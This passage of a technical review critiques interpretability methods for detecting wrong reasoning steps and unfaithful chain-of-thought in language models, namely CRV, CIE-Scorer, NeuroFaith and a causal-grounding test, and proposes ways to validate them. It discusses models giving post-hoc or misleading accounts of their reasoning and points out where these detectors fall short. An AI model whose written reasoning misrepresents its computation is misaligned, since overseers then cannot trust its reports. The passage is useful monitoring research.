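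Zhao and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and had the model solve problems step by step. They built an attribution graph for each step and reduced it to statistics such as the number of features left after pruning, the strength of their activations and the density of their connections. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict whether the step was correct from these statistics.

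In two synthetic datasets, one of Boolean expressions and one of arithmetic, a program could check every step. For the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels. CRV did better than every method they tried that uses only output probabilities or raw activations:

| Task | AUC of CRV | AUC of the best other method | Correct steps that CRV flags when it catches 95% of errors |
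|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The last column matters most when errors are rare. In the Boolean data, 0.2% of steps are wrong, so 10,000 steps contain about 20 errors. If CRV were set to catch 19 of them, it would also flag about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker, which seems right.

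The classifier also transfers poorly. Its AUC on GSM8K was only 0.57 after training on arithmetic, and 0.44 after training on Boolean expressions, which is worse than chance. Training on all three datasets together raised it to 0.71. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics about how the graph is connected lowered the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out those about activation and influence lowered it to 0.88. The classifier therefore seems to depend less on the graph's connections, which are what a written "so" or "because" describes.

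CRV does not compare the graph with the sentence. Every number in Haiku's account of 36+59 is correct, including the carried 1, so a perfect error detector would not flag it. A wrong step can also be faithful, and an experiment by Zhao and colleagues may contain an example.

Llama had to evaluate 7*((5+9)+7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, but then multiplied the result by 7, writing 7*14=98, when it should first have added the other 7. CRV flagged this step. The researchers traced the flag to a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote that it would add 7, got 21 and finished with the correct answer, 147. They also report fixing another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

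The multiplication was a mistake, but the sentence about it was probably true. The model wrote that it was multiplying, and a feature for multiplication helped to produce those words. The evidence that explains the error thus supports the written step. (The support is limited, because a feature in the last layer can directly affect only the next token. The experiment explains why the model wrote "Multiply" but not how it got 98.)

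### Two graphs from one model's activations

To compare a model's computation with its chain of thought, CIE-Scorer builds two graphs, one meant to represent the computation and the other the text. Each node in both graphs is a sentence of the chain of thought.

Tracing every token would be expensive, so the method first selects a few in each sentence. It discards the tokens about which the model was most certain. For each of the others, it substitutes a different token, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. A token's importance is

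$$I = \tilde{N}\,(1 + \beta \tilde{H})$$

where $\tilde{N}$ is the size of those changes and $\tilde{H}$ the model's uncertainty, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The method then traces a graph back from the last selected token, using only features at the selected positions. Compared with CRV, this reduces the number of traced tokens by 62–69% and roughly halves the peak memory.

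These shortcuts may remove what a reader most needs to see. After "Half of 28 is", a model is probably almost certain of "14", so the filter would tend to drop the token that states the value. A graph limited to features within the sentence also can't show that a number came from the question or, as with Haiku's 0.8, from an answer the user suggested.

A graph neural network, which turns a graph into a list of numbers, converts each sentence's graph into one vector. The vectors for the text are averages of the model's activations in one middle layer over the tokens of each sentence. A small trained network called an adaptor translates them into the same space. Both sets of vectors then get edges by the same rule. For an earlier sentence $i$ and a later one $j$, with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$,

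$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[\,j = i+1\,] + \lambda \max\left(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)\right)$$

Each sentence has an edge to the next one, plus edges to later sentences, weighted by how similar the two sentences' vectors are. The method scales the weights of the edges out of each sentence so that they add up to 1.

To compare the graphs, it uses the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

$$\text{FGW} = \min_{\pi} \left[\,(1-\alpha) \sum_{i,k} \pi_{ik}\, d_{ik} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i,k} \sum_{j,l} \pi_{ik}\, \pi_{jl}\, g_{ij,kl} \right]$$

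Here $\pi$ is a soft pairing of the nodes, in which $\pi_{ik}$ is the share of weight that pairs sentence $i$ in one graph with sentence $k$ in the other. The term $d_{ik}$ is the squared distance between the vectors of those two sentences, and $g_{ij,kl}$ is the squared difference between the edge from $i$ to $j$ in one graph and the edge from $k$ to $l$ in the other. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of these two terms, and the distance between the graphs is the smallest total that any pairing gives.

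The chain "Half of 28 is 14. Adding 5 gives 19." has two sentences, so both graphs have a single edge of weight 1. Suppose the squared distance between a sentence's vectors in the two graphs is 0.2 for the first sentence and 0.4 for the second, and the squared distance between different sentences' vectors across the graphs is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, pairing each sentence with itself gives 0.15, half the average squared distance of 0.3. Pairing them crosswise gives 0.75, because the vectors differ more and the edges point in opposite directions. The score is the lower value, 0.15.

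Whether 0.15 is large depends on training. The method adjusts the graph neural network and the adaptor on chains that people have labelled, with this loss for a chain with score $s$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-y)\,s + y \max(0,\, m - s)$$

The label $y$ is 1 for unfaithful and 0 for faithful, and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, the chain about marbles would contribute 0.15 to the loss if it were labeled faithful, and training would push its two graphs closer together. If it were labeled unfaithful, it would contribute 0.35, and training would push the graphs apart until the distance between them reached 0.5. After training, the detector classifies a chain as unfaithful if its score exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data.

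The labels determine which differences between the two sets of vectors count toward the distance, so the distance is not a measure of mismatch independent of the labels.

Calling one of the graphs external is also misleading, because both come from the same model's activations on the same sentences and neither contains an interpretation of what a sentence claims. When Haiku writes that it "carried the 1", its average activations over that sentence probably represent carrying, and the graph for a token in the sentence shows how the model came to write about carrying. The two could match perfectly even though neither graph covers the earlier pass that produced 95, which is what the sentence describes.

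The edges have a similar weakness. In the internal graph, an edge between two sentences means that their vectors are similar, not that the result of one fed into the other. A final sentence that depends entirely on the first might have only a weak edge from it because the two are about different things. Neighbouring sentences always have an edge in both graphs, whether or not one depends on the other. A small distance between the graphs is therefore poor evidence that a chain of thought has the causal structure it describes.

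### What the human labels record

The labels for CIE-Scorer come from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark that Shen, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains chains of thought for questions on logic (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). The task is to decide whether a chain reflects the model's internal reasoning. But according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, the labels are based on observable signals, which human annotators judged by predefined criteria. The two main kinds of unfaithful chain are post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer already chosen, and spurious chains, whose steps don't really connect with the question or the answer.

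That description mentions neither graphs nor activations, so the annotators presumably saw only the question, the reasoning and the answer. They could spot a conclusion that doesn't follow, or reasons that look chosen to fit the answer, but they couldn't see when the model formed its answer. They would probably label Haiku's account of carrying as faithful because it is fluent and correct. They might also label clumsy reasoning as unfaithful even if the model had done exactly what it wrote.

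A detector that learns from such labels could be picking up internal mismatch, signs in the text, or some of both. One way to find out is to compare it with a method that has only the text. The benchmark results include a language model that judges each chain from the text with a detailed list of criteria:

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | Text judge, accuracy | CIE-Scorer, F1 | Text judge, F1 |
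|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 52.9% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7% | 69.2% |

(The paper gives the last two rows of CIE-Scorer's results the other way round in its ablation study, with one F1 value slightly different. The F1 gains stated in its text agree with the version here, though it also claims a gain in accuracy of 5.4 points on AQuA over the best earlier method, where these figures give 3.3.)

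F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. The text judge comes within about 4 F1 points of CIE-Scorer on three of the four datasets, so much of what the labels record seems to be visible in the text. But CIE-Scorer has much higher accuracy on LogicQA and TruthfulQA, which suggests that activations help predict the labels.

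That comparison is uneven because CIE-Scorer was trained on labels from the benchmark and the judge was not. The eleven competing methods include a version of CRV retrained on the same labels, which ran out of memory on two datasets and did worse than CIE-Scorer on the others. They don't include a classifier trained on the text alone. Even if CIE-Scorer clearly beat such a classifier, it could still have learned the annotators' criteria from the model's activations, which contain a great deal of information about the text, perhaps including whether its argument is coherent.

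Two further results fit either explanation. In the first, the researchers trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another. When tested on LogicQA, a detector trained on TruthfulQA reached 90% of the F1 of one trained on LogicQA itself, but most transfers to or from AQuA reached less than half. Textual signs of bad reasoning may well differ between verbal questions and algebra, and internal mismatches may too.

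In the second, post-hoc reasoning correlated more strongly with differences between the vectors (0.58) than with differences between the edges (0.22), while spurious chains correlated more strongly with differences between the edges (0.61) than between the vectors (0.24). The researchers expected this pattern. But the types come from the benchmark's taxonomy, so the correlations can't show that a chain labelled post-hoc was actually post-hoc.

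The published figures also don't show how often CIE-Scorer flags a faithful chain as unfaithful. If F1 treats unfaithful chains as the positive class, an accuracy of 69.0% and an F1 of 60.8% on LogicQA imply that it correctly flagged about 24% of all chains and correctly passed about 45%. The other 31% were errors, so the share of faithful chains it wrongly flagged could be anywhere from zero, if every error was a missed unfaithful chain, to 41%, if every error was a false alarm.

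### Concepts in the text and concepts in the model

NeuroFaith takes a claim from a model's explanation and looks for it in the model's activations. One version deals with two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model might answer "Sweden" and explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. A second language model extracts "Ingmar Bergman" from the explanation. Bhan and colleagues then look for Bergman in the activations at the last token of "Persona", using Patchscopes, a technique that copies an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it. They take two descriptions from each of seven layers in the Gemma 2 models. If any of the fourteen mentions Bergman, the explanation counts as faithful.

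In Gemma 2 27B, 68.8% of the explanations for right answers passed, compared with 60.2% of those for wrong answers. In Gemma 2 2B, explanations for wrong answers passed more often (57.6%, compared with 48.4% for right answers), which is further evidence that an answer can be correct without its explanation being faithful, or vice versa. Even when the models answered correctly, the descriptions contained the true intermediate entity only 48–65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may sometimes take a shortcut that skips this entity, as Haiku partly does when it goes from Dallas to Austin.

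Passing this test shows at most that the model represented Bergman, not that "Sweden" depended on him. It may not show even that, because Patchscopes inserts the copied activation at the third or fourth layer of the new run, which leaves most of the model's layers to process it. Those layers could produce "Ingmar Bergman" from an activation that contained only *Persona*, even if the original run never took that step. A true explanation could also fail the test if the model represented Bergman at a position the test doesn't examine.

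The other version of NeuroFaith does test use. The model sorts news articles or legal clauses into categories and explains its choice. For each concept in the explanation, such as "economic trends", Bhan and colleagues take as its direction the difference between the average activations for texts with and without it. They then subtract more and more of this direction at the end of the input and fit a line to the probability of the chosen category:

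$$p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The slope $\beta_1$ is the importance of the concept, and they set it to 0 if it isn't statistically significant. The faithfulness of the explanation is the share of its concepts with positive importance. (As printed, this has the wrong sign, since erasing a concept that supports the answer should make the slope negative. It is probably a slip in the write-up.)

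For correct classifications of news, the average faithfulness score was 54.6% for Gemma 2 2B, 96.0% for the 9B model and 74.0% for the 27B model. These scores may overstate how faithful the explanations are. The significance test has no minimum effect size, and a model without random sampling gives the same probability every time, so a linear fall from 90.0% to 89.9% would count as significant. The score also ignores concepts that influenced the model but don't appear in the explanation, so an explanation that correctly named only one of five such influences would get 100%.

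Bhan and colleagues also train a probe that predicts their scores from activations, with F1 between 61% and 75%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma models made about 9–11% of unfaithful explanations of two-step answers faithful, as measured by the same score. The direction probably doesn't represent faithfulness in general, because in the 27B model, the directions for two-step questions and for legal clauses were negatively correlated (cosine similarity −0.37), and suppressing an existing direction for hallucination worked almost as well.

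#### Removing what two runs share

The causal-grounding test doesn't involve reading the rationale at all. Wang and colleagues run the same question twice, once with a direct answer and once after a chain of thought, and keep only the cases where both runs give the same answer. A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at the point where the model is about to answer. The researchers remove from the direct run every feature that the two runs share and calculate

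$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer and $r$ and $r'$ are the activations before and after the removal. They interpret a large $\Delta p$ as evidence of a faithful chain of thought.

Averaged over layers, $\Delta p$ ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on easy science questions. On multiple-choice questions, it peaked in the middle or late layers in most of the models. The overlap between the two runs is a poor predictor of $\Delta p$. Of the cases with above-median $\Delta p$, only 53% also had above-median overlap, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

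Wang and colleagues also ran controls. Removing the same number of features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the change was the same size. Sparing the features that respond to the bare letter of the answer preserved 99.7% of the effect. When they spared the features that recur in over 90% of questions, the whole effect remained in the Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained in Llama 3.1 8B on logic questions.

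The shared features clearly matter for the answer, but this may not be because the written reasoning is faithful. Removing an equal number of the strongest features in the direct run, shared or not, had a slightly larger effect, so the shared features may just be strong ones that any run on the question would depend on. In one example, about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features include one for Chinese names in Latin letters and one for exam-style text. Removing such features could make the answer less likely regardless of the reasons written in the chain of thought.

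Comparing $\Delta p$ between models also requires care, because it can't exceed the answer's initial probability. On logic questions, the average $\Delta p$ was 0.64 for Qwen3-8B and 0.51 for Qwen3-1.7B. As a share of the effect of removing all active features, the figures are closer, at 0.96 and 0.90. Much of the gap in $\Delta p$ may therefore reflect the larger model's confidence rather than greater faithfulness.

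Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) had earlier tried something like the reverse in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. According to Wang and colleagues, Chen's team trained separate autoencoders for runs with and without reasoning, copied features from the runs with reasoning into those without, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. An increase shows that features from a run with reasoning can steer a direct answer, but not that the model would have relied on them without the copying.

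### Validation against a known computation

Wang and colleagues compared their measure with several others on Llama 3.1 8B and found weak correlations, including 0.30 with CIE-Scorer's distance. A larger distance is supposed to mean a less faithful chain, so the positive correlation means the two measures tend to disagree, unless the distance's sign was reversed, which the paper doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues regard low correlations as a sign that each measure captures something different. That may be so, but correlations would also be low if some of the measures didn't work.

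They argue that nobody can settle this, because no ground truth exists for a model's reasoning and people can't judge it from outside. That is mostly right for a large model in ordinary use, but networks with known mechanisms could provide a test, as they could for human annotators.

Suppose one small network adds by carrying, like the ones Kruthoff trained, and another combines the sum's last digit with an estimate of its size. A researcher writes a rationale for 36+59 based on each method, then pairs each rationale with each network. Each rationale is faithful in one pair and unfaithful in the other, so a judge that sees only the text will classify exactly half of the four pairs correctly. To score higher, it needs information about the networks' computation.

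Networks this small don't write sentences, but CIE-Scorer requires the model's activations for the sentences it scores. A compromise is to give a language model the same written reasoning after two different prompts, only one of which contains an answer suggested by the user. Interventions can then show whether the suggestion determined the number in the reasoning. These labels are less certain than those for a network built by hand, but they don't depend on how the reasoning reads.

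A cheaper check needs no new labels, because it deliberately pairs a rationale with the wrong computation:

- For CIE-Scorer, combine the text graph of one problem with the internal graph of another problem of the same type. If the score hardly changes, the detector was not relying on a match.
- For NeuroFaith, replace Bergman in the explanation with another director and count how often the replacement also passes.
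- For the causal-grounding test, take the chain of thought from a different question with the same answer letter. The shared features should then have much less effect.

CRV makes no comparison, so there is nothing to mismatch.

Bhan and colleagues compared NeuroFaith with two older measures, extending a 2025 protocol by Zaman and Srivastava. Their test used in-context editing, which gives a model new facts through its prompt. NeuroFaith did better in six of nine settings. Controlling what a model is told is useful, but it doesn't show how the model used that information. A model told that someone else directed *Persona* might still answer from memory.

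The results of any test should include the false-positive rate beside the accuracy, as they do for CRV, and should give it separately for different kinds of claim. A score might rarely flag true statements about intermediate facts, such as "Dallas is in Texas", but often flag true statements about method, such as "I carried the 1". A single average would hide the difference, and a user who wanted to check a sum would not know how far to trust a flag.
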